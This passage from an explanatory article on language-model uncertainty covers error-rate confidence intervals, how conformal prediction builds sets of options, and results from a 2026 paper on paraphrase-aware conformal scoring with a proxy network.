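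Chance also affects the error rate measured at a given threshold. With 22 errors in 600 accepted answers, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 2.4% to 5.5%, so the true rate could still be above the limit. The practitioner can label more questions or choose a higher threshold. Either way, they should choose the threshold on the fitting data and measure the reported error rate on the scoring data, because the threshold that looks best on one sample usually does a little worse on the next.

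### Returning a set of options

A system can also return several options and promise that the right one is among them at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction does this using any confidence score, calibrated or not. For a rate of $1-\alpha$ and $n$ labelled questions, it works as follows:

1. For each labelled question, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option.
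2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 labelled questions and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A question whose options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08 gets a set of two, and a question whose top option has a probability of 0.93 gets a set of one.

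The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 90 is therefore 90%. (Papers on the method call this rate coverage, which is not the coverage in the table above.)

The 90% guarantee is an average over all questions. Sets may miss the right option more often on hard subjects, and sets with only one option may be right less than 90% of the time. Anyone who lets a system answer automatically when the set has one option still needs to measure its error rate on those questions. The guarantee holds even when the probabilities are poor, but the sets become larger and less useful.

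Rewording can break the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, because the new questions no longer resemble the labelled ones. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to prevent this by averaging the scores over six paraphrases of each question. They also replaced the letter probabilities with those of a small proxy network, which takes the language model's internal state as input and is trained on labelled questions to predict the right option. They tested the method on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, two of them medical, each with 10,000 six-option questions, and set a coverage target of 90%.

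When both the labelled and the test questions were reworded, Qwen3-8B's sets contained the right option between 89.9% and 91.5% of the time on all seven benchmarks. In the harder test, only the test questions were reworded, as happens when users phrase things differently from the labelled set, and the rate was between 89.6% and 95.9%. Averaging letter probabilities over the paraphrases without a proxy fell short in every case, with rates of 82% to 88%.

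A separate check on five of the benchmarks, averaged over three random seeds, gave less favourable results. The rate was 85.5% on MMLU, 87.6% on the dialogue questions, and between 89.1% and 93.1% on the other three. The guarantee holds after rewording only if paraphrasing a reworded question produces the same range of paraphrases as paraphrasing the original, and Xin and colleagues say they have not established this for their system. It is safer to label questions phrased the way users phrase them.

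They also separated the contributions of the proxy and the paraphrases. These figures are averages over the same five benchmarks, with only the test questions reworded. The last column shows how many options entered or left the set when the question was reworded.

| Source of the probabilities | Options per set | Right option included | Options changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, one wording | 2.89 | 91.4% | 0.36 |
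| Letters, average of six paraphrases | 2.04 | 86.1% | 0.58 |
| Proxy, one wording | 1.37 | 89.6% | 0.20 |
| Proxy trained on paraphrases too, one wording | 1.36 | 90.0% | 0.20 |
| The same proxy, average of six paraphrases | 1.33 | 89.8% | 0.17 |

The proxy accounts for about 97% of the reduction in set size from 2.89 options to 1.33. Averaging over paraphrases made the sets somewhat more stable but hardly changed their size and did not raise accuracy. The proxy trained on thousands of labelled questions from the same benchmark, which makes its success less surprising. On the summary benchmark, accuracy rose from 59.7% with the letters to 94.4% with the proxy, so the proxy improved task performance as well as the probabilities.

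The full method took between 22.7 and 83.4 times as long as a single run of the language model. On MMLU, with questions processed one at a time, the time per question rose from 20 milliseconds to 1.6 seconds. Writing the paraphrases took 67% to 97% of the total time. The proxy with one wording was as fast as the plain model, so someone with enough labelled questions and access to the model's internal states can get nearly all of the reduction in set size without paraphrasing.
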